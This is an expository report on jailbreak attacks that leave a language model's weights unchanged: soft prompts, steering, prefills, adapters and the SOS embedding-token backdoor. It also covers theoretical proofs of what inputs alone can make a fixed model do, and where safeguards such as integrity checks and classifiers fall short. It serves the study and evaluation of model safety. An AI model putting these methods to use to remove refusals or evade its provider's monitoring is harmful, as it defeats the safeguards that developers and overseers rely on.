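# Attacks that leave a language model's weights unchanged

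## What it means to leave a model's weights unchanged

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers learned from data during training and stored in a file, and on whatever reaches the model while it runs. Developers also train most models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. People who want to defeat that training, either to misuse the model or to test it, often change the weights by training the model a little further, which is called fine-tuning. But they can also leave the weights unchanged and instead alter the wording of the request, the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, or the first words of the answer, or they can attach a small component to the model. If any of these methods gets the model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent, the result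 is called a jailbreak.

When an attack leaves the weights unchanged, the company that released the model can't detect it by comparing the model file with the original, as it could with fine-tuning, and has to look for other evidence. How much it can see depends on who runs the model. Users of a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, reach it only through the provider's servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma, and run it where the developer can't see how it is used.

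"Unchanged" is a less clear word than it looks, though, and the reason lies in where the weights sit in the computation.

### How a model turns text into text

For the larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a piece of software called the tokenizer first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary of 201,088 entries. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a vector (list) of 2,880 numbers. The table is learned during training, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes it as a parameter that developers optimise jointly with the rest of the network.

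The vectors then pass through 36 layers. Much of the work in a layer consists of steps that Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write as

$$h_{i+1} = W h_i + b,$$

where $h_i$ is the vector that comes in, $h_{i+1}$ the vector that goes out, $W$ a matrix of weights and $b$ a further list of weights, the bias. Between such steps the model applies fixed non-linear functions, and a mechanism called attention lets the vector at each position draw on the vectors at earlier positions. The intermediate vectors $h$ are the model's activations. They differ with every input, while $W$ and $b$ stay the same from one input to the next.

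After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by another table and gets one score for each token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, the model computes $p(t_{n+1} \mid e_{1:n})$, the probability of the next token $t_{n+1}$ given the embeddings $e_1$ to $e_n$ of everything so far. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation of $m$ tokens is therefore a product:

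$$p(t_{n+1:n+m} \mid e_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(t_{n+i} \mid e_{1:n+i-1}).$$

Settings control how the software picks each token. A low "temperature" makes it favour the most likely token, a high one makes its choices more varied, and other settings limit it to the few most likely tokens.

The weights are the lookup table at the start, the matrices and biases in the layers, and the table at the end. The text, the activations, the probabilities and the rule for picking a token are not weights. In this account, a refusal is a continuation that training has made likely. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) note in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that a refusal typically shows in the first tokens of the response. This is one reason control over those tokens is useful to an attacker.

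### The problem an attacker solves

We write $\theta$ for all the model's weights, $x$ for the request and $y$ for the behaviour the attacker wants, such as an answer that opens by agreeing to help. A loss $L$ measures how far the model is from that behaviour, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to $y$. If $y$ has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it, the probability of all three is 0.125 and the loss is about 2.1. If the attacker raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.3 and the model will produce $y$ roughly three times in four.

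Someone who fine-tunes the model lowers the loss by choosing new weights:

$$\min_{\theta} \; L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big).$$

Someone who works with a frozen model, one whose weights stay as they are, holds $\theta$ fixed and chooses something else, $z$:

$$\min_{z} \; L\big(f_\theta(x, z),\, y\big).$$

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, set out this problem for the case in which $z$ is a handful of extra vectors beside the embeddings of the request. They distinguish an individual attack, which fits one $z$ to one request, from a universal attack, which looks for a single $z$ that lowers the average loss over many requests:

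$$\min_{z} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i, z),\, y_i\big).$$

The universal form is more worrying because an attacker who has found $z$ can try it on requests that weren't used in the search. Schwinn and colleagues tested whether this works. They put no limit on the size of the vectors because they wanted to measure the model's worst case.

The problem is harder when $z$ is text than when it consists of numbers. If $z$ consists of numbers, the attacker can use the same procedure that training uses to compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Applied to $z$, it computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry, and the attacker then moves $z$ in the direction that helps. If $z$ is text, the attacker can't take small steps, because tokens are discrete. The attacker also can't try every string. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025),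 in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so finding one that works takes a good search method or luck. An attacker who can only send text to a hosted model can't compute how the loss would respond, and has to work from the model's replies or search on an open-weight model and see whether the result carries over.

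Not every attacker searches for $z$. Some write it by hand, and others ask the same question repeatedly. Schwinn and colleagues treat repeated sampling as an attack, and count it as a success if any of the answers contains the information that the model should withhold. If a model answers a forbidden question 1 per cent of the time, a hundred independent tries give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one answer.

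Fine-tuning changes $\theta$, so anyone who copies the new weights also gets the new behaviour. An attack that leaves $\theta$ fixed and acts through $z$ works only while $z$ is present, so the attacker has to supply it each time. On a hosted model, that means sending $z$ through the provider's servers, where the provider can look at it. A short prompt can hold very little information, so if it gets a detailed and correct answer from a model, most of that detail must have been in the weights already. Kuo and colleagues make the same observation about fine-tuning attacks, which they say often remove refusals rather than teach the model anything new.

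### What an attacker can choose, and the access it takes

| What $z$ is | What it changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt: ordinary tokens | The text the model reads | Text access, which every user of a hosted model has |
| Soft prompt: optimised vectors that need not match any token | The vectors that enter the first layer | A copy of the model, or an interface that accepts vectors |
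| Activations (changing them is called steering) | The intermediate vectors in one or more layers | Control of the software that runs the model |
| Prefilled answer | The first tokens of the answer | A copy of the model, or a hosted model that accepts prefills |
| Sampling settings | How the software picks a token from the probabilities | A copy of the model, or a hosted model that exposes the settings |
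| Adapter: a small set of added weights | The output of the layers it attaches to | A copy of the model, or a provider's customisation service |

The last column lists the access an attacker needs to use $z$, but finding $z$ can require more. For example, an attacker may search for a hard prompt using full access to one model's weights. The resulting prompt is only text, so anyone can paste it into another model.

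An attacker with a copy of the model can use every row of the table. Access to hosted models varies, and providers have been closing off some of the rows. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for Claude's programming interface, describes prefilling as an ordinary feature. If the last message in a request has the assistant's role, the response continues directly from it, which helps developers who want an answer in a set format. On models that do not support prefilling, such a request returns an error. Anthropic also rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, along with two settings that limit the choice to the most likely tokens. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts these settings, since a November 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warns that text generated with them might lack the company's watermark.

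Images complicate the distinction between hard and soft prompts. Claude accepts images as well as text, and a model has to turn an image into vectors before it can use it. The 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) uses a single matrix multiplication to map patches of the raw image into the same space as the token embeddings. A user who uploads an image to such a model is therefore supplying vectors that need not match any token. However, the user controls only the pixels, and so can supply only vectors that some image produces.

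### Adapters, which add weights and leave the file alone

An adapter is a small set of trained weights attached to a frozen model. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap substitute for fine-tuning. Where the original layer computes $Wx$, the layer with the adapter computes

$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which together hold far fewer numbers than $W$. Their product $BA$ is the same size as $W$, so it can be added to $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect before training. In GPT-3, the largest model Hu and colleagues used as an example, the vectors have 12,288 entries, so a square matrix $W$ that maps one such vector to another holds about 151 million numbers. If $A$ has four rows and $B$ has four columns, the two together hold 98,304 numbers. The adapter for the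 whole of GPT-3 took 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model.

An adapter kept separate from the weights leaves the file that holds $W$ identical to the original, and an operator who detaches the adapter has the released model back. But the model that answers the user computes with $W + BA$, as it would if somebody had altered $W$ itself. Hu and colleagues point out that one can also carry out the addition once, store the sum in place of $W$, and undo it later by subtraction. *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, presents this merging as the normal step before use, because the merged model takes no extra time to run. The merged and unmerged models give the same answers, apart from rounding, but comparing their weight files with the original would reveal a change only in the merged model.

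A provider's weights file can therefore be intact even when the model doesn't behave as released, so whoever checks the file also has to check what the software loads alongside it. For the same reason, researchers who sort attacks by their effect, such as Che and colleagues, group LoRA with changes to the weights.

### SOS, which changes the file and claims to leave the weights alone

The SOS attack has the opposite problem. Yang and colleagues had in mind people who download an open-weight model, alter it and publish their own copy. Such copies are popular, often because the publisher has quantised them, storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. In March 2024 one user's quantised version of Llama 2 had 248,317 downloads, compared with about 1.4 million for the original.

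The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker freezes the model and optimises a vector that produces the desired behaviour when placed beside the embeddings of a request. The vector is a soft prompt, and at this stage the model's file is unchanged. In the second, the attacker writes the vector into the lookup table as the embedding of some token. Anyone can then feed the vector to the model by typing that token, without having to control the model's numerical inputs directly. In a test with 100 harmful questions, one altered model, Vicuna-7B, refused four.

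Yang and colleagues write that "the actual weights of the model remain unchanged", but in the same passage they say that the attacker modifies one of the embeddings stored in the model file. Both statements can be true only if "weights" means the matrices inside the layers and excludes the embedding table.

That usage has some merit. If a request does not contain the trigger token, the model never looks up the altered row, and since every other number is unchanged, the answer is the same as before. This makes the alteration hard to notice by testing. However, whether the answer stays the same depends on the model's design. Some developers use one table both to look up tokens at the start and to score them at the end. This is called weight tying, which *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examines. In such a model, a new row would also change that token's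 score at every step, whatever the request.

The case for counting embeddings as weights is stronger. Embeddings come out of training like the rest of the network, they sit in the same file, and developers count them as parameters. OpenAI's total of 116.83 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b includes 1.16 billion for the two embedding tables, and Google DeepMind lists 1.41 billion embedding parameters for the largest Gemma 4 model. In small models, embeddings can be the majority of the parameters. The two tables make up 73.4 per cent of the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and 9.2 per cent of the version with 2.8 billion. Companies sometimes leave embeddings out of a headline figure. Google DeepMind describes one Gemma 4 model as having an "effective" 2.3 billion parameters out of 5 billion, and the difference is mostly a further set of embeddings. But the effective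 figure describes how much computing the model needs, and the embeddings it leaves out are still in the file.

SOS changes weights, if weights are the numbers learned in training and stored in the model file, but it changes very few. In a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, one token's embedding is 2,880 numbers, or about one in every forty million weights. Yang and colleagues also describe a version in which the attacker invents a new token and adds a row for it to the embedding table. This leaves every number the developer released unchanged and only makes the file larger. Comparing the file with the original would reveal either version, but only if someone does it. A person who downloads a quantised copy can't make this comparison, because quantising has already changed the file.

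### Why some researchers call activation changes tampering

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the stored weights unchanged, but Xu and colleagues show that changing a bias can have the same effect. A steered layer computes $Wh + b + mv$, where $v$ is a chosen direction and $m$ is its strength. Replacing the bias $b$ with $b + mv$ gives the same sum without changing the activations separately. Whether the attack counts as changing a weight therefore depends on where the attacker stores the vector.

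Kuo and colleagues study abliteration, a technique that removes from a model's activations a direction associated with refusing. One can do this each time the model runs, but they build the removal permanently into the weight matrices. They still describe the attack as one that works at run time without fine-tuning. That is accurate, since no training takes place, but the attack does change the weights, and a reader who takes "without fine-tuning" to mean "without changing the weights" will misclassify it.

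Che and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining tampering as any attack that modifies the weights or the activations, as opposed to one that changes only the input text. Of the six tampering attacks in their study, four alter the weights. The other two leave the weights unchanged and instead disturb the embeddings of the input or activations deeper in the model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) adopt the same definition in *TAMPERBENCH*. The definition groups attacks by the access they need. Changing either weights or activations requires getting inside the running model, which a person typing into a chat window cannot do. But under this definition, readers cannot tell from a claim of "tamper resistance" alone whether a developer has tested changes to the weights or to the activations. Eight of the nine attacks that Hossain and colleagues run are forms of fine-tuning, and only one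 works on embeddings.

### The safeguards in question

Refusal training teaches a model, after its main training, to decline harmful requests, either from examples of good refusals or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep those refusals working after someone fine-tunes the released weights. TAR includes simulated fine-tuning attacks in the training, while SEAM trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general ability. Removal of dangerous knowledge is meant to leave the model with nothing dangerous to reveal, either by filtering the training data, as OpenAI did for hazardous biology in gpt-oss, or by "unlearning", further training meant to suppress what the model has already learned. A file integrity check computes a short fingerprint of the model file and compares it with the original's. A safety classifier is a separate model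 that screens inputs, outputs or activations and can block an exchange. In account monitoring, the provider watches how customers use the service over time and can cut them off. Anthropic, for example, invites developers to attach an anonymous identifier for each of their users, which it may use to detect abuse, and has a specific error message for organisations it has disabled for trust and safety reasons.

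A model's refusals, tamper resistance and missing knowledge are properties of its weights, so every copy has them. Classifiers and account monitoring are part of the service around the model, and someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that it cannot add further protections or revoke anyone's access once the weights are public.

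## Proofs about how far inputs alone can change a fixed model

A developer that has published its model's weights can rely only on the safeguards those weights contain, so it would like to know whether any weights could guarantee safe answers to every input. Theorists have instead studied which behaviours someone can produce in a model with fixed weights by choosing the input freely. Several have proved that, under certain assumptions, these include every behaviour in some very large class. They call a model with this property universal.

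Claims of universality differ in strength. Some proofs construct the weights of a universal model, which shows only that such a model exists. Others show that almost every model with random weights is universal. Neither kind covers trained models such as Llama or Gemini, so a claim about one of those needs a separate argument. Any of these proofs may also show that a suitable input exists without giving a way to find it.

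### Models built to be universal

The networks in these proofs are transformers, the design of stacked attention and other layers that current language models share. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, put a soft prompt $P$ in front of a request $X$ and asked which functions from requests to answers a single transformer could then compute. In their setting a request is a sequence of $m$ vectors, each with $d$ entries between 0 and 1, and an answer has the same shape. The target function $f$ has to be Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than some constant times the change in its input. They proved that for any tolerance $\epsilon$ there is one transformer $g$ and one prompt length such that every $f$ with the same constant has a prompt $P$ for which

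$$d_p\big(g([P,\cdot]),\, f\big) \le \epsilon,$$

where $d_p$ is an average distance between the two functions over all requests. The weights of $g$ depend on the tolerance and on the class of functions, and only the prompt depends on $f$.

The proof replaces the continuous range from 0 to 1 with a grid. There are finitely many functions from grid points to grid points, and on a fine enough grid one of them lies within the tolerance of $f$. Wang and colleagues give each of these functions its own prompt and construct a transformer that reads the prompt and applies the matching function. The transformer in effect looks up answers in a table that the prompt's writer has to supply. If requests and answers are single numbers on a grid of ten values, there are ten billion functions, and a prompt of ten grid values can specify any of them by listing its outputs. If each request and each answer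 is instead a pair of two-entry vectors, the list takes 20,000 prompt vectors.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved a similar result for computer programs and hard prompts. They constructed one finite transformer that can compute any computable function, with a prompt for each function that works on inputs of any length. This property is called Turing-completeness, after the Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer. The prompt is a program in a small language that Qiu and colleagues designed. Its instructions move along one of two tapes of zeros and ones, write a digit, jump to another instruction or halt. The transformer executes the program one instruction at a time and records each step in its output, so that it can later work out what the tapes contain. A computation that takes $t$ steps on a Turing machine takes at most on the order of $t \log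 t$ steps of output.

Those written steps are essential because a transformer without them can't compute even simple functions, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a form of attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models spread it over many. The theorem's main limit for safety is that Qiu and colleagues chose the weights, so it may not apply to a developer's own model.

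### Random models

That hope would be weaker if universality were common. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) presents another hand-built network, whose internal weights are all 0 or 1, and then shows that random weights also work. The network can exactly reproduce the output of any transformer with a given number of layers $L$ and heads $H$, the attention mechanisms that run side by side in each layer. Only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors, changes from one target transformer to another.

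The proof follows every route that information can take through the target. A route uses one head in each layer, so a target with $H$ heads in each of its $L$ layers has $H^L$ routes. The embedding matrix stores the target's weights in a separate block for each route, and the fixed weights select the right block at each step. If the fixed weights are random, the proof instead finds the embedding matrix by solving a system of equations, which has a solution unless certain matrices are degenerate. This happens with probability zero.

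This is further from a prompt attack than the title suggests, because the embedding matrix is part of the model file and replacing it changes weights, as the SOS attack does for a single token. The construction is also far too large to be practical. For a network with 32 layers of 32 heads, it needs more than $10^{48}$ numbers for each token. Liu and colleagues proved that for any method that copies the target's attention patterns exactly, the count of numbers per token must grow exponentially with depth. Their proof does not extend to standard layer normalisation, a rescaling of activations that most language models use.

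A result by Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, does concern a soft prompt. They took a single attention layer with random weights and proved that, with probability one, a suitable prompt makes it approximate any function in a broad class, roughly those that vary without sudden jumps. The proof rests on a resemblance between attention and an old statistical method, kernel regression, which estimates $f(x)$ from known values $y_i$ at sample points $x_i$:

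$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}.$$

This is a weighted average in which nearby samples count most, and $h$ sets how near they have to be. Because attention also computes a weighted average with exponential weights, Hsu and Lai use one prompt vector for each sample and choose it so that attention gives it the sample's weight and value from the formula. Each vector must satisfy a few linear equations, which have a solution whenever certain rows of the weight matrices are linearly independent, as random rows almost surely are. Attention also includes the request in the average, but Hsu and Lai make this term negligible by raising the scores of all the prompt vectors.

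For the smoothest functions in the class, halving the squared error takes about four times as many prompt vectors if the inputs vary in two dimensions and about 2,000 times as many if they vary in twenty. More importantly for safety, the prompt contains the values $y_i$. A random network has not been trained, so whoever writes the prompt must already have samples of the function. Someone who wanted a dangerous recipe from such a network would have to put the recipe in the prompt. This kind of universality measures how flexibly a network can use its input and is not evidence that the network contains harmful information.

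### A given trained model

A proof that an existing model is universal, meaning that it can run any program, must use the weights the model already has rather than choose them or draw them at random. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved this by testing a model on a finite list of rules. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, later used a shorter list. Both used a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer from the 1960s. It reads the first two symbols of a string, finds the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end, deletes the first symbol and repeats. Lewandowski and colleagues constructed a universal Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, so if a model applies all the rules correctly, it is universal too.

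The researchers then used automated trial and error, guided by the rules the model had got wrong, to find a better system prompt, the set of instructions that precedes every input. With the final prompt and no change to its weights, Meta's open-weight model Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct applied every rule correctly. The test used a temperature of zero, so the same input always produced the same output. In the earlier experiment, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 had applied 2,027 rules correctly under a single system prompt, also with its weights fixed.

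This claim is about a given trained model, and it holds for one with ordinary refusal training. Its implications for safety are limited, because software around the model has to feed it two symbols at a time and keep the growing string, and any program that can look up 1,857 rules could replace the model. Lewandowski and colleagues correctly conclude that a prompt exists for any computable behaviour, but the prompt has to contain a program for that behaviour. For instance, an attacker could have the model simulate a copy of itself with the refusals removed, but would first have to write that copy, with all its weights, into the input.

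Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained networks. They kept each network frozen and trained only a codebook that translates the 249 symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a minimum size, networks of several designs carried out all 1,857 rules. The researchers infer that training doesn't expand what a model can compute in principle, but adds "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour.

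Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, reached trained models by another route, with a theorem that does not depend on how training chose the weights. They asked whether a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. In many language models each part of a layer has the form

$$g(x) = f(N(x)) + x,$$

where $N$ rescales the incoming vector and $f$ is the part's main computation. After rescaling, the vector can't exceed a certain length, so $f(N(x))$ can't either. Now fix any target output $y$. An input $x$ produces it if $x = y - f(N(x))$. The right-hand side is a continuous function of $x$, and it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every such function leaves some point of the ball where it was, and that point is the input we need. Since every layer can produce every output, so can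 the whole stack.

Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, at least in theory, safety training can't make it impossible for such a model to produce harmful outputs. In a demonstration on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they found input vectors that made it produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article. The article was published after GPT-2 was trained, so the sentence must have come from the vectors.

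That example also shows that surjectivity reveals little about what a model has learned, since a function that returns its input unchanged is surjective too. So in tests of soft prompts, a harmful answer is weak evidence of harmful knowledge if the tester could choose the vectors freely and already had the answer to aim for. The theorem also requires the attacker to control the vector at every position, and it concerns the outputs of a single pass through the network. In ordinary use, people send tokens, and the model adds its own tokens one by one. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their results do not directly apply to that case, so the theorem leaves open whether text alone can produce a given sentence.

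### What a prompt cannot do

For some tasks, no prompt is enough. Wang and colleagues considered a single layer with fixed weights and two requests that end in the same vector $x_0$, and asked for a different output at that last position in each case. They proved that one can choose the requests and outputs so that no prompt of any length produces both. When a prompt $P$ comes before request $X_i$, attention at the last position gives

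$$\mathrm{Att}(x_0,[P,X_i]) = \lambda_i\, \mathrm{Att}(x_0,X_i) + \mu_i\, \mathrm{Att}(x_0,P),$$

with $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$ positive. The prompt can change these two multipliers, but the vector it contributes, $\mathrm{Att}(x_0,P)$, is the same for both requests. To get the right output for one request, that vector has to lie in a particular cone, the set of all positive combinations of two directions. The other request requires it to lie in another cone. Wang and colleagues chose the examples so that the cones do not meet.

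The proof assumes that the attention matrices have full rank and that the rest of the layer maps few different vectors to the same output. In a test with vectors of ten numbers, lengthening the prompt reduced the error only up to a point, while fine-tuning the layer or adding a small LoRA adapter reduced it almost to zero. So a prompt can't change a single layer's behavior in every way that changing its weights can, even though in some settings context acts as an implicit weight update.

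It is not known whether similar examples exist for several layers. Wang and colleagues have only a conditional result for deep networks. Each layer consists of two blocks, attention and a small feed-forward network, and adds each block's input back to its output. If every block shrinks the differences between its inputs, what it adds can never cancel the difference between two requests, so no prompt can make them lead to the same output. But Wang and colleagues' upper bound on how much attention can magnify differences rises with the size of the prompt vectors, so the condition is not guaranteed to hold when the vectors are large. When they tuned a soft prompt for the language model LLaMA 7B, its vectors grew until the loss stopped falling. The result therefore doesn't constrain an attacker who, like Schwinn and colleagues, puts no limit on the size of the vectors.

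Limits on soft prompts also apply to hard prompts, because a token's embedding is one of the vectors a soft prompt could use. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, found further limits that come from length. A prompt much shorter than the answer hardly changes the answer's average loss per token. With a prompt much longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to any two requests that have the same length and end in the same token. Both effects arise because attention averages over the text, so a small part of the text has little influence. They also proved that, for some sets of requests, no transformer can give every possible combination of answers using prompts whose length grows no faster than some power of the answer's length. This is because the outputs for two of the requests become too similar as the prompt gets longer.

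This is consistent with the result of Qiu and colleagues, because their transformer has specially designed weights and a form of attention that can single out one position in a text of any length. The text lengths at which the limits take effect depend on the model, and the theorems don't give those lengths for any model in use.

The limit on short prompts does not rule out an attack, because it applies to the average over a long answer, and a refusal usually appears in the first few tokens. If a model assigns low probability only to the opening of a harmful answer and is likely to continue once it has begun, a short prompt has to change only the opening, which barely affects the average. If the model assigns low probability to every part of the answer because it never learned the content, a short prompt won't help much.

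### Counting the behaviours a prompt can select

Regardless of how the model works, a prompt of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ carries at most $n \log_2 V$ bits, and a set of numbers carries at most as many bits as it takes to store them. The following figures are this report's own calculations, except for the adapter size, which Hu and colleagues gave for GPT-3.

| What the attacker chooses | Bits, at most |
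|---|---|
| Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 332 |
| Twenty soft vectors of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers | 1.3 million |
| A LoRA adapter of 35 megabytes | 280 million |
| Eight billion sixteen-bit weights | 128 billion |

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{20}$, or $10^{100}$, prompts of twenty tokens. If the same input always gives the same output, these prompts can produce at most $10^{100}$ different behaviours. There are $10^{500}$ possible answers of a hundred tokens, so for any one request the prompts can produce at most one in $10^{400}$ of these answers. A text prompt would need about 79,000 tokens to carry as many bits as the twenty soft vectors.

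Random sampling makes little difference to the bound. Yu and colleagues proved a version that counts an answer as reached if the model gives it a probability of at least $e^{-\alpha}$. The probabilities of all answers add up to one, so a single prompt can reach at most $e^{\alpha}$ answers. Once the answer is long enough compared with the prompt, there are more possible answers than all the prompts together can reach, whatever the model's weights.

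But the count doesn't show whether a prompt can produce a harmful answer. Nearly all the unreachable answers are gibberish. If a model can either refuse a request or answer it, one bit of input is enough to select which. A model that ignored its input would have only one behaviour, however long the input was. A provider therefore can't make a model safe just by limiting prompts to twenty tokens, or conclude that a model is unsafe just because it accepts long ones.

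The count is more useful for tracing where an answer came from. Twenty tokens hold about as much information as 42 characters of uncompressed text, so if the model replies with a long set of correct instructions, most of that content must have come from the weights. Twenty soft vectors can hold 164 kilobytes, enough for the whole set of instructions, so a tester can't draw the same conclusion about them without other evidence that the vectors didn't contain the content. Such evidence could be that the same vectors also worked on requests that weren't used to find them.

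### Whether anyone can find the input

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point without giving a method for computing it, and Jiang and Haghtalab point out that their result does not guarantee an efficient search. In *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, a survey of such proofs, Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) note that universality guarantees often leave open whether training can find the solution. Some proofs do give a method. Anyone who has the weights of Hsu and Lai's network can compute the prompt by solving their linear equations. Qiu and colleagues' prompt is a translation of a program, so anyone who can write the program can write the prompt. Both methods depend on the simple or specially designed networks in the proofs, and neither carries over to a large trained model.

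Liu and colleagues saw in their experiments that a solution can exist without training finding it. They froze the internal weights of their universal networks and trained only the input and output tables. One task required the model to follow a chain of three look-ups in a text, where guessing gives 20 per cent accuracy. The same kind of network with all its weights trained reached 99.5 per cent, but the hand-built universal network reached only 39.2 per cent and the random ones 32.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the search, since the networks have the capacity to do the task. When they added layer normalisation and residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, accuracy rose to 100 per cent for the hand-built network and 92.6 per cent for the random ones. Both additions are standard in language models,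 so a search that fails on a simplified network may succeed on a realistic one.

Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a good enough hard prompt exists is NP-complete, given a transformer, a set of requests with their desired answers, and a limit on the prompt's length. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly by running the model, but a fast method that always determined whether one exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof takes a logic puzzle whose conditions must all be true together and constructs a transformer for which a good enough prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result holds even for a single request, and finding the best prompt is at least as hard.

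A developer can't treat this NP-completeness result as protection, because it concerns the hardest cases, which here are transformers with puzzles built into their weights. The search may be easy on any particular trained model. The problem that Yu and colleagues analysed also requires an exact, word-for-word answer, while an attacker will accept any of a huge number of answers that contain the same information. Experiments are needed to measure how often real text attacks succeed.

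An attacker who wants a universal jailbreak has a further problem, which is to find a prompt that also works on requests outside the search. Yu and colleagues bounded the risk that it won't. Suppose the attacker tests prompts of up to $\ell$ tokens, from a vocabulary of $T$, on $N$ requests drawn at random. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the success rate of every such prompt on the sample differs from its success rate on all requests by at most

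$$\frac{\sqrt{8\,\ell \ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For twenty tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95 per cent confidence, the author calculates that the attacker would need about 195,000 requests to guarantee a difference of at most ten percentage points. Yu and colleagues also showed that the guarantee can't be much better in general. By their formula, there is a model and a range of requests for which, nine times in ten, some nineteen-token prompt will succeed on a sample of fifty requests and fail on at least 90 per cent of the rest. If a short prompt fitted to a few dozen requests works on new ones, the reason must lie in the particular model, for example in a refusal mechanism that many requests share.

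## Proofs that a change outside the weights can equal a change inside them

A prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, but it can make the model compute exactly what a model with different weights would compute without the prompt. Some kinds of steering can do the same. The proofs take a few lines of algebra and, unlike most of the universality theorems, apply to models that people use.

### A prompt as a change to a matrix

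In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector at the current position, and a feed-forward network then multiplies the result by a matrix $W$. Say this vector is $a$ when the model reads a request alone, and $a+d$ when some context, such as an attacker's text, comes first. The difference $d$ is what the context contributes at that position. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked whether a different matrix could make up for the missing context. It would have to satisfy

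$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = W(a+d).$$

The term $Wa$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves $\Delta W\,a = Wd$. One solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(Wd)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2},$$

since $a^{\top}a = \|a\|^2$, so multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives back $Wd$. The only condition is that $a$ isn't zero. Everything in the network after $W$ then receives the same numbers in both cases and produces the same output.

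For example, let $W$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, $a = (1,0)$ and $d = (0,1)$. With the context, the network computes $W(a+d) = (1,1)$. The formula gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W+\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the new matrix turns $a = (1,0)$ into $(1,1)$ with no context at all.

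Since $\Delta W$ is one column times one row, it has the form of the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Adding to it any matrix that turns $a$ into zero gives another solution, but Dherin and colleagues proved that $\Delta W$ is the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. They also proved that it has no effect on vectors at right angles to $a$. In the example, the new matrix still turns $(0,1)$ into $(0,1)$.

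A real layer also adds the feed-forward network's input to its output. Without the context, that sum lacks $d$, so the modified model needs a second change that adds $d$ to the network's final bias. Once the first layer's output matches, the second layer receives the same vector, and the same argument applies to it. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained to fit linear functions. The original model with the context and the modified model without it agreed to about a millionth at every layer.

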